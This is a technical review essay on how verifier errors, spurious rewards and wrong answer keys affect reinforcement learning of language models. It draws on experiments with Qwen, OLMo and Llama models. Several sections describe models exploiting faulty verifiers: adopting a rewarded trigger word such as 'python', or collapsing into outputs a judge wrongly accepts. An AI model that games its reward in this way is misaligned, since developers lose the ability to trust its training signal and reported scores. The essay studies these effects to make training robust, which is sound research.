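In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used four responses to each of 64 questions. No question recurred, so an error could persist only through a feature that responses to different questions share.

Control verifiers randomly passed 20% or 50% of wrong responses, or rejected 20% or 50% of correct ones. Other verifiers made deliberate errors tied to a feature of the response. One passed any response containing "python", another passed any response containing "Certainly", and others passed wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. Two more rejected correct answers because of their format. After training, each model was tested on 500 new questions, with 16 responses per question.

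| Verifier error during training | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@16 | OLMo pass@1 | OLMo pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 86.2% | 16.2% | 75.8% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| Random: half of wrong responses pass | 82.2% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| Random: half of correct responses fail | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the right one pass | 69.2% | 87.4% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
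| Responses with "Certainly" pass | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% |
| Responses with "python" pass | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| Correct responses with a LaTeX formula marker fail | 85.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Correct responses without that marker fail | 85.1% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 90.0% |

Randomly passing half of all wrong responses lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. With the "python" trigger, its score fell from 20.6% before training to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues note that such a collapse can happen even when the false positive rate starts very low.

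The "Certainly" and numerical tolerance errors made accuracy plateau instead. With the tolerance, the false positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then passed, so the responses in most groups received identical rewards. This left the model little to learn from, and accuracy stayed near the level it had reached by then.

Part of the Qwen model's gain before its plateau may be sharpening. Sampling the untrained model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0 raised its pass@1 from 20.6% to 53.3%, most of the way to the 64.3% it reached after training with the "Certainly" trigger. Its pass@16 after that run was also within a percentage point of the clean run's. OLMo had a larger gap, with a pass@16 of 82.6% after training with the same trigger and 96.2% after clean training.

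The collapse and the plateaus recurred across three seeds, with two other algorithms (Dr. GRPO and SAPO), and in a shorter run of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3. But all of these runs used the same arithmetic task, with triggers the experimenters chose by hand.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues observed that the models adopted the way of answering that goes with the rewarded word, rather than just inserting the word into their usual answers. A response that mentions "python" probably offers code when the answer should be a number, while one that opens with "Certainly" goes on to work through the calculation.

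To measure this difference, they defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*ᵢ, summed over the responses i in Sₜ

Sₜ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A*ᵢ is the advantage that response i would get from a correct verifier. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger are right more often than the others in their groups. For example, if the model solves every question 20% of the time and the groups are large, a conditional advantage of −0.13 means that responses with the trigger are right about 15% of the time, and +0.27 means about 31%.

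They then used three-word phrases as triggers and trained OLMo once for each phrase, for up to 300 steps. All the phrases occurred in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Thirty had a positive conditional advantage, and about as many had a negative one. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Frequency × advantage | Final accuracy |
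|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. After training on "reason step by", the model repeated the prompt over and over and never answered. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared during training and did no harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, frequent or rare, led to a plateau because they spread along with correct answers until nearly everything passed.

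In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the drop in accuracy follows a phrase's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. The experiment supports a role for each factor, but the drop does not follow their product. In the table, the phrase with the largest product lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while a phrase with a negative product half that size led to total collapse. The product measures how strongly a correct verifier would reinforce the phrase, but the damage also depends on how fast the faulty verifier spreads it.

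The bandit model may explain why initial frequency matters so much. A type of wrong response that always passes gets the same reward as a correct one, and among types with equal rewards, the most common gains the most. At the start of training, 5.9% of responses contained "Let me verify", while correct answers were already about three times as common. Correct answers could therefore take over first, and once nearly all responses passed, training no longer favored the phrase.

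Training cannot reinforce a trigger that the model never produces. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and its learning curve matched the one with clean rewards. When the trigger was "Certainly", it did worse than the base models, apparently because it could answer correctly without that opening, so the word was only weakly related to correctness. It also collapsed under most of the numerical tolerances. It could already produce nearly right answers, which the tolerances rewarded.

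Some features are hard for a model to control even when they occur often. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong responses whose length fell within a set interval, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3. These rewards delayed training but did not stop it. Wide intervals were easier to hit, as were intervals near a length of 300, where responses settle under clean training.

### Triggers that fire only some of the time

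A trigger can harm training even if it does not earn a reward every time. When "python" earned a false reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen run headed toward collapse, began to recover after about step 100, and ended below the clean run. At 50%, the model did not exploit the trigger, and its curve was close to the clean one.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that is too low. But the formula uses the rewards of a correct verifier, so the conditional advantage is the same however often the error fires. Average rewards explain the result better. If responses with "python" are almost never correct, they earn about 0.8 on average when the error fires 80% of the time, and about 0.5 when it fires half the time. Honest attempts earn their pass rate on average, so they earn more than responses with the trigger once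 that rate exceeds about 80% or 50%, respectively. A trigger that starts out rare may not have taken over by then. If the error always fires, honest attempts can never earn more than responses with the trigger.

A verifier's average error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues halved the numerical tolerance by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. The verifier then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet training ended worse, especially for OLMo. With a two-sided tolerance, the right answer lies in the middle of the accepted range, so aiming at it leaves the most room for error. With a one-sided tolerance, the middle of the range is a wrong answer, so the rewards favor consistent over- or underestimation.

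### False negatives that the model learns to avoid

A systematic false negative encourages the model to change the form of its answers, but the verifier still rewards only correct responses. When the verifier rejected correct answers containing the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula, both models stopped using the marker and then learned almost as well as with clean rewards. The opposite rule, which rejected correct answers without the marker, lowered OLMo's score by 8.9 points and Qwen's by 0.5.

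In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every response that a language detector classified as English, so nearly all correct answers failed at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the detector. Both models then improved, after a longer delay than in the format tests.

A model can't always avoid a false negative. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject area, no response there earns a reward, and the model learns nothing from those questions. Avoiding a false negative can also affect whether the model triggers a false positive. Egashira and colleagues combined the rejection of English with the "Certainly" trigger and let the rejection take precedence. Qwen's Chinese answers did not contain the word, so Qwen was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

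### How often a correct check is needed

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one on some training steps. For the triggers that caused a plateau, one correct step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the trigger that caused collapse, one correct step in ten only slowed the fall slightly, but one in two prevented the collapse.

The model usually kept the trigger even when the correct checks worked, and the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1. The model learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Every response then passed the faulty verifier, so steps that used it contributed no gradient, and the model learned only from steps that used the correct one. A run that uses the correct verifier once every ten steps then learns from about a tenth of its steps, which accounts for the delay. With "python", the faulty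 steps also push the model away from correct answers before it has learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning.

### Persistent errors in real unit tests

Not every persistent false positive spreads this way. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang compared two ways of rewarding the same model on 250 Python tasks from MBPP. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task. The other used the extra tests from MBPP+, a later extension with about 105 per task. Both used the same five seeds, groups of 8, no KL penalty and 400 steps. Before the runs, Zhang fixed the main comparison and how large a loss would count as harmful.

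A wrong program that passes the original tests passes them every time it appears. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B earned 8.37 points more training reward with the original tests than with the extra tests. When both trained versions were scored with the extra tests on 292 held-out tasks, the one trained with the original tests was 0.20 points behind (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74), within the 1.5-point limit set in advance.

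The bound is less reassuring than it looks because both versions of training raised held-out accuracy only a little, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, a second set of programming tasks. The largest loss in the interval would be about a third of the average gain.

The share of false positives among rewarded responses barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. In two smaller models from other families, the share stayed flat in one and fell in the other. Zhang then trained those two models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the test would probably have missed a four-point rise in one of them, Llama-3.2-1B.

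A manual audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives in the Qwen runs confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. The others mostly came from unusual conventions, time limits or faults in the extra tests. So the 8.37 points overstate how much wrong code the original tests rewarded.

Training did favor some of this code. In 12% of groups with at least one passing response, every passing response was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests. But the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, at similar or higher rates among programs that passed the original tests. Zhang concludes from an exploratory analysis that the weak tests select for errors the model already makes and do not introduce new ones.

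### Why one kind of error spreads and the other does not

The clearest difference is how many questions a single trick works on. Writing "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, so an update on one question made the trick more likely on all the others. A wrong program that passes the three tests of one MBPP task earns no reward on another task. On the task with the most rewarded false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training also had little repetition to reinforce.

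The leaky tests also left most of the signal intact. False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded responses on the 77 training tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky, and 2.1% on the other 173. A program that passes even a weak test suite has usually solved much of the task, so rewarding it is closer to rewarding "to the result" than "reason step by". This comparison is only an analogy, because Zhang did not measure conditional advantage.

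The runs may also have been too short for task-specific errors to have much effect. The reported counts imply that each 400-step run sampled 6,400 responses in 800 groups, so each task appeared about three times. The arithmetic models, by contrast, could use their trigger on 64 questions at every step.

Real verifiers can have shared triggers too. Gupta and Joshi survey work by Zhao and colleagues in which a model trained against a language-model judge ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. They also cover a study by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Weak unit tests may also reward habits that work across problems, such as skipping corner cases. Chen and colleagues suspected that this habit caused the sudden drop in their run with weakly tested problems.

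A check before training predicts the damage better for some kinds of verifier error than for others. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. That share predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The prediction held because the model's errors stayed much the same. For a trigger like "python", the false positive rate measured before training is close to useless, so it has to be measured again on the model's responses as training proceeds.

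## Wrong answer keys

With a wrong answer key, every correct response to the question fails, so the false negative rate b is 1. The false positive rate a is the share of wrong responses that happen to give the false answer. J = 1 − a − b is therefore −a, which is zero or negative every time the question comes up. Flipping 20% of rewards at random leaves J at 0.6 on every question. If 20% of the questions have wrong keys instead, J is zero or negative on those questions and 1 on the rest.

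The damage depends on how often the model gives the false answer. A random number rarely matches any response, so it rarely causes an update, but a common mistake often matches and causes one. If a group of 8 has three correct responses, two that give the false answer and three that are wrong in other ways, the two that match the key get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including the correct ones, get −0.58. In the bandit model, the false answer spreads as fast as a correct answer with the same starting probability would under a perfect verifier.

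Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key inactive if the model has no chance of producing it and active if it has some chance. In practice, they count a key as inactive if the false answer does not appear among the sampled responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, using strings the model was unlikely to write as inactive keys and wrong answers from its own responses during training as active keys. With 10% of keys wrong, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with inactive keys and 38.2% with active ones. With 90% wrong, accuracy was 36.2% with inactive keys and 21.7% with active ones, the latter below the untrained model's 24.8%.

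### Correct answers in a set of "incorrect" labels

Shao and colleagues made the strongest claim that training tolerates wrong answer keys. They reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored within five points of a cleanly trained one on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang (2026) checked those keys in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The keys were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set, that an automatic check had marked wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were right. The checker had rejected some because the problem had several valid answers and the dataset stored only one, and others because the format differed.

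To clean the set, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong keys with that list using a symbolic checker, and had GPT-5 judge the keys that the checker counted as wrong. They inspected 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, added the errors they found to its instructions, and repeated the process. They found no errors in the last 100, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Errors by GPT-5 Pro do little harm, because a key that matches a mistaken entry on its list is only removed from the set. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems. If 16.4% of the original keys were correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct keys only about 1% of the time, so either the first sample was unlucky or the cleaned set still contains some correct keys.

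### Training on keys that are all wrong

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set for three passes, using GRPO with groups of 16 and no KL penalty. Compared with clean keys, the wrong keys lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME competition and 8.5 on AMC, an easier competition. The model trained on wrong keys scored level with, or up to 5.6 points below, a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

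They also varied the share of wrong keys. The loss rose from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and they conclude that no rate is safe. The evidence for that is weaker at low rates, where the loss is small. Their figures for AIME at 100% differ by 1.4 points between two parts of the paper, and clean runs elsewhere vary by about as much from seed to seed.

Wrong keys also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The model trained on them beat the untrained model at pass@1, but at pass@k for k above 1 it fell behind by up to 6.1 points. This would be expected if training sharpened the model toward answers it already favored, some of them wrong. Consistent with this, average reward during training was 149% higher with the false keys than with clean ones, because the model already tended to give the false answers. The entropy of its output, which measures how spread out its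 choices are, was 9% lower. Its answers on AIME shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

Each problem came up only three times in these runs, so memorizing false answers probably explains little of the loss on new problems. A more likely cause is that the keys contained no information about correctness, so the model learned little beyond what format rewards teach and lost some of its variety.

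Random keys did more damage. Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random integer from 1 to 1,000 as its answer, and the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one, even though they stopped training after two passes because pilot runs had collapsed. If random keys produced no updates, the model would have stayed where it started. Accidental matches may explain the collapse. If one response in a thousand matches its key, a step with 64 problems and 16 responses each contains about one match. That response gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 63 problems contribute nothing, so the whole step depends on that one match. Adam's rescaling can turn even these rare, meaningless gradients into steps of ordinary size.

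### Algorithms that did not help

With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to plain GRPO:

- Dr. GRPO;
- DAPO, which also clips increases and decreases in probability at different limits;
- TIS, which adds to DAPO a correction for differences between the model that samples and the model in training;
- SAPO, which adapts the clipping;
- PGFC, a reward correction by Cai and colleagues for random verifier errors, which they supplied with the true noise rate.

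None of them beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean keys. Their pass@k was no better.

These methods change how strongly a reward affects the update, but none of them uses information about which keys are wrong. DAPO discards groups with identical rewards, which removes the inactive keys but leaves the active ones. The inactive keys cause no reward-driven update anyway. PGFC uses one overall noise rate, whereas here J is 1 on half of the questions and zero or negative on the other half.

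### Human errors in database queries

Artificial errors in answer keys may not resemble the mistakes people make. Zhu and Kang therefore used BIRD, a dataset known for its many annotation errors, in which the task is to translate a question into a database query (Text2SQL). They drew 600 training examples at random. One author proposed a correction for each faulty example, and a second checked it. They corrected 372 of the 600, or 62%.

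Five models, from Qwen3-32B to DeepSeek-V3.1 with 685 billion parameters, were trained on the original and the corrected versions of the training data. A query earned a reward of 1 if it returned the same result as the reference query. On a test set whose own errors had been repaired, the models trained on the original annotations scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. PGFC did not close the gap, and with GPT-OSS-120B it did worse than plain GRPO.

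The effect went in the same direction for all five models, which makes this the best evidence that natural annotation errors matter. Zhu and Kang don't report how often the models wrote the annotators' faulty queries, so it's unclear how the errors do harm. They could be mostly active, or mostly inactive and harmful only because they waste the 62% of examples they affect.

### Why other studies find high tolerance

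Contamination probably explains only part of the disagreement. The original set had 83.6% wrong keys instead of 100%. If the drop in score grows linearly across Zhu and Kang's sweep, it would be about 8.3 points at 83.6%, and the correct keys would account for about 1.5 of the roughly four points between the two studies. The drop may grow faster near 100%, but Zhu and Kang describe no run on the uncleaned set, which would have shown how much of the gap contamination explains.

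Part of the dispute is over how to describe similar results. Lv and colleagues found that flipping 40% of rewards lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, and they described training as tolerant of noise. Zhu and Kang found that making 50% of the answer keys wrong lowered the score by a little over three points with their best algorithm, and they described noise as destructive.

Random flips and wrong answer keys also do their damage at different error rates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes from earlier work that the overall error rate can explain how training behaves when the errors are random flips. That rate is a poor guide when the answer keys are wrong. Flips redrawn at each visit do little harm up to about 30%, but at 50% J is zero on every question and training collapses. If half of the questions have wrong keys, the model still learns from the other half. At low rates, however,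 wrong keys start to do harm sooner than flips because their errors don't cancel over repeated visits.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that some models tolerated many wrong keys even when those keys stayed the same throughout training. For each question they chose to corrupt, they sampled 96 responses and made the most common wrong answer the key. With up to 30% of keys wrong, most of their models performed about as well as models trained on clean keys. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Llama models deteriorated once 50% of keys were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

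Their experiments with small datasets suggest why. Training on only eight correctly labeled problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 29.7 points, and training on 2,048 problems had raised it no further by the time the eight-problem run leveled off. If 70% of 2,048 answer keys are wrong, 614 are still correct, far more than the eight that produced this gain. The number of correct keys may therefore matter more than their share, at least for a model that mostly needs to bring out what it learned in pretraining.

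Wrong answer keys can hurt training if there are enough of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) altered keys by small amounts or changed their sign. Training still went well with 60% of the keys wrong. With 90% wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example, even though about 120 correct keys remained. Models often make sign errors and near misses, so the model probably gave some of these wrong answers and was rewarded for them.

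Yang and colleagues' theory of early training explains how correct keys can outweigh wrong ones. Through the shared weights, an update on a correctly labeled question also raises the probability of correct answers to other questions. The correct answer to a mislabeled question gains ground as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

ρ = γ × C / (γ × C + N)

where C and N are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labeled questions, and γ measures how much learning carries over between them. If γ is 0.5 and C equals N, the limit is one third. For inactive keys N is zero and the limit is 100%. The result also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the false one. That assumption is doubtful for keys that came from questions the model had just answered wrongly, as in Zhu and Kang's set.

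Pretraining also affects how well a model tolerates wrong keys. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with mostly wrong keys as with clean ones, so the model was fitting whatever answers the keys contained. After they trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion further tokens of mathematical text and on worked reasoning, it improved even when 70% of the keys were wrong.

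### Wrong boxes and labels for images

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, tested models that take images as input. The main task was to point to the right element in a screenshot, with 500 screenshots for training and 500 for testing. To make a wrong key, they replaced the correct box with one of the same size at a random place that did not overlap it.

| Model | Untrained | 100% wrong | 50% wrong | 20% wrong | Clean |
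|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.6% | 71.0% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.2% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 48.6% | 49.2% | 56.8% | 63.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 11.2% | 17.0% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 55.2% |

With 20% wrong boxes, the models kept 80% to 97% of the gain from clean training, and with 50% they kept 45% to 63%. With only wrong boxes, three of the four ended where they started, as one would expect if inactive keys produce no update, which is also Xu and colleagues' explanation. It isn't clear why random keys left these models unharmed but made Zhu and Kang's models collapse.

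Wrong labels did more harm on a second task, identifying which of 37 pet breeds an image shows after training on four images per breed. With all labels wrong, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 54.7%. The model can easily answer with a wrong breed, so its answers matched the wrong labels more often.

Xu and colleagues also added a term to the objective that first increases the entropy of the model's output and later decreases it. With 50% of the boxes wrong, this term raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 76.2% to 80.2%. It also raised accuracy by 4.8 points when every box was wrong, so it can't work only by protecting the information in correct keys. With 50% of the boxes wrong, it lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy by 7.6 points.

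### Repairing keys during training

Correct keys on some questions make the model better at the others, so its own answers can eventually be more reliable than a bad key. Yang and colleagues use this in Online Label Refinement. After about five passes over the data, the trainer replaces a question's key with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of the responses has been rising and it was the majority answer most often on earlier passes.

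| Share of wrong keys | Inactive keys | With repair | Active keys | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

*Average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks.*

Repair helped in every row, though unevenly, by an average of 3.6 points for inactive keys and 3.9 for active ones. With active keys, the repaired run scored higher at 50% wrong than at 30%, so differences of a few points may be chance. In the run with 50% active keys, more than 90% of the replacement answers were right, and dropping either condition cut that accuracy by about 20 points. A standard technique from image classification, which trusts the examples with the smallest loss, ended at only 18.1% in the same setting.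 In GRPO, a small loss often means only that all the responses in a group got the same reward.

Repairing a key with the model's majority answer helps least on questions the model usually gets wrong, which is where a key matters most. Training on a wrong key can also make its false answer the majority before repair begins, and repair then leaves the key unchanged. Two studies of training on majority answers alone indicate how often a wrong majority becomes correct. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, and 13 of those had a correct majority after 20 training steps. *TRUER* (2026) found no steady improvement in reward accuracy as a small Qwen model trained on MATH-500. It also found many questions where a correct answer was among the samples but lost the vote.

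The training framework *DE-Venus* (2026) uses a stricter version of the rule, replacing a key only if the new answer passes a fixed reliability threshold and beats the existing key by a set margin. This should protect correct keys better but leave more wrong ones in place. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtain true answers to a small number of selected questions and use the model's own answers for the rest. They report more stable training than with the model's answers alone, which tends to collapse.

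## Random, format-only and code-pattern rewards as controls

Zhu and Kang's models had higher pass@1 after training on wrong answer keys than before, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a model learned from correct rewards. Verifiable-reward training may also teach a model to finish its responses, put the answer where the checker reads it, or settle on one style of reasoning.

To measure how much of a gain comes from such side effects, researchers run a control with the same model, data, algorithm and number of training steps, but with a reward that ignores whether the answer is correct. If the control gains as much as the original run, the original gain is no evidence that the model learned from correctness. If the control gains less, only the difference is evidence that it did.

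### One model, five rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Spurious Rewards* (2025, revised February 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with math-focused pretraining, on the DeepScaleR problems using GRPO with groups of 16 and no KL penalty. They varied only the rule that assigns each response a reward of 0 or 1. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

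| Rule for a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| The answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| The answer matches a most common answer that was marked wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| The response contains a non-empty boxed answer | 13.8 points |

The abstract of Shao and colleagues' revised paper repeats the figures for correct and random rewards. The other three figures come from the first version. Random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhu and Kang later found that some of the "wrong" labels were right.

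Which control scores higher depends on when training stops. At step 150, the model trained on the format reward scored 71.4% and the one trained on the random reward scored 65.0%. By step 300, the format-reward model had fallen to about 63% and the random-reward model had risen to about 71%.

The gap between correct and uninformative rewards was wider on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, the format, random and wrong-label rewards each raised the score by about 10 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the model, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

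Only the coin-toss reward is strictly blind to correctness, with J equal to 0 on every problem throughout training. The format reward carries some information about correctness at first. About 78.9% of the untrained model's responses contained an answer that the evaluation could read. If an answer must be readable to count as correct, every correct response passes the format check, as do about 58% of the wrong ones, so J pooled over all problems starts at about 0.42. The format run therefore measures the gain from learning to state an answer, not the gain under pure noise.

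Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of rewarding each response. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 all raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points after a period of drift, though at different speeds. A probability of 0 changed nothing because every advantage was zero.

The run at 0.001 is hard to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's random answer keys, which probably rewarded responses about as rarely but left the model below its starting point. The results may differ because a random key can only reward responses that give a whole number, or because of the training settings or chance.

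### Finding the code habit

To find out what the uninformative rewards were reinforcing, Shao and colleagues read answers the models wrote before RL training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, wrote the program's output itself (10.816653826391969), then gave the exact answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning and track it during training by counting responses that contain the word "python".

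Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and responses without code 28.0%. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) With the majority-vote, wrong-label and format rewards, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly and reached 95.6%.

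With correct rewards, the share of code instead rose at first and then fell as the model became better at reasoning in ordinary language. At step 150, the model trained on correct rewards used code on 47% of the test problems, compared with 82% for the model trained on random rewards. Random rewards reproduced most of the gain in accuracy, but the two models didn't learn the same thing. The size of the gain is therefore poor evidence of learning from correctness, but the control doesn't show that the model learned nothing from correct rewards.

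The switch to code accounts for much of the improvement under random rewards. At step 150, the trained model solved 78 more problems than the untrained model. Of these, 64 came from the 142 problems that the untrained model answered in ordinary language and the trained model answered with code. On the 268 problems where both used code, accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

The switch may not have caused the improvement. On the 33 problems that the model answered in ordinary language before and after training, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 93.9%, at least as much as on the problems where it switched. This is a small sample, and training itself determined which problems were in it. Still, the model may have improved on these problems for reasons unrelated to code, for example because it stopped repeating itself or leaving out the final answer. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding any response without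 a string repeated more than ten times also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

### Rewarding and forbidding code

A correlation between code and accuracy can't show whether code helps, so Shao and colleagues tried both increasing and reducing the use of code. First, without any training, they forced every response to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to use Python |
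|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | none | 36.8% | −21.6 points |

Forcing models to use code helped the two that were more accurate with code than without it and hurt the others in the table. The comparison between the last two accuracies for OLMo2-7B-SFT is unreliable because only about ten of its 500 responses had no code.

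Shao and colleagues then trained with a reward of 1 for any response containing "python" and 0 for all others. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers, and the Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening. Other models gained little. The same trigger caused the collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, where responses containing the word were probably rarely correct. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% of correct responses and 50% of wrong ones contained code before training, so the Python reward had a J of about 0.30 at the start, pooled over all problems.

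To forbid code, Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only to responses that met the original condition and did not contain "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed by reward:

- The format reward no longer improved the model at all.
- The wrong-label reward gained as much as before on MATH-500, but less on the AMC and AIME competitions.
- Correct rewards still produced gains.

The format reward therefore seems to have worked mainly by making code more common in the model's answers, while training on the wrong labels helped for some other reason, perhaps partly because some of those labels were correct.

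Excluding responses with code from the reward helped models that wrote code badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with the plain format and wrong-label rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when those rewards also excluded code. A reward that ignores correctness can thus raise or lower the same model's score, depending on which behavior it reinforces.

### Models that did not gain

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved with every reward except the random one. Both 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 models improved clearly only with correct rewards. The Llama3 models stayed flat or got worse with uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute these differences to habits that each model family acquired in pretraining.

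Random rewards did little for OLMo2-7B, so a gain from correct rewards in that model is easier to credit to correctness. But random rewards that fail at one point in a model's development may work at another. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the coin-toss control on OLMo-2 checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. They tested the checkpoints on synthetic grade-school word problems, which the model can't have memorized as individual questions.

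At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. The developers then continued pretraining on a more selective mix of data. After only 5 billion more tokens, the model solved 13.5% of the problems, and random rewards raised this by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of that gain, reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%. Over the 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. One or two runs on one checkpoint therefore can't establish whether a model family responds to random rewards.

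### An irrelevant prompt

The gains above also depend on the untrained model's accuracy, which varies with the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts. The highest accuracy, 68.8%, came from a prompt that put a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text before the question. This is 19.4 points above the default prompt, almost as much as the 21.4 points gained from 300 steps of training with coin-toss rewards.

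| Prompt | Untrained accuracy | Readable answers | Remaining gain, random rewards | Remaining gain, correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 21.4 points | 29.1 points |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 15.0 points | 22.7 points |
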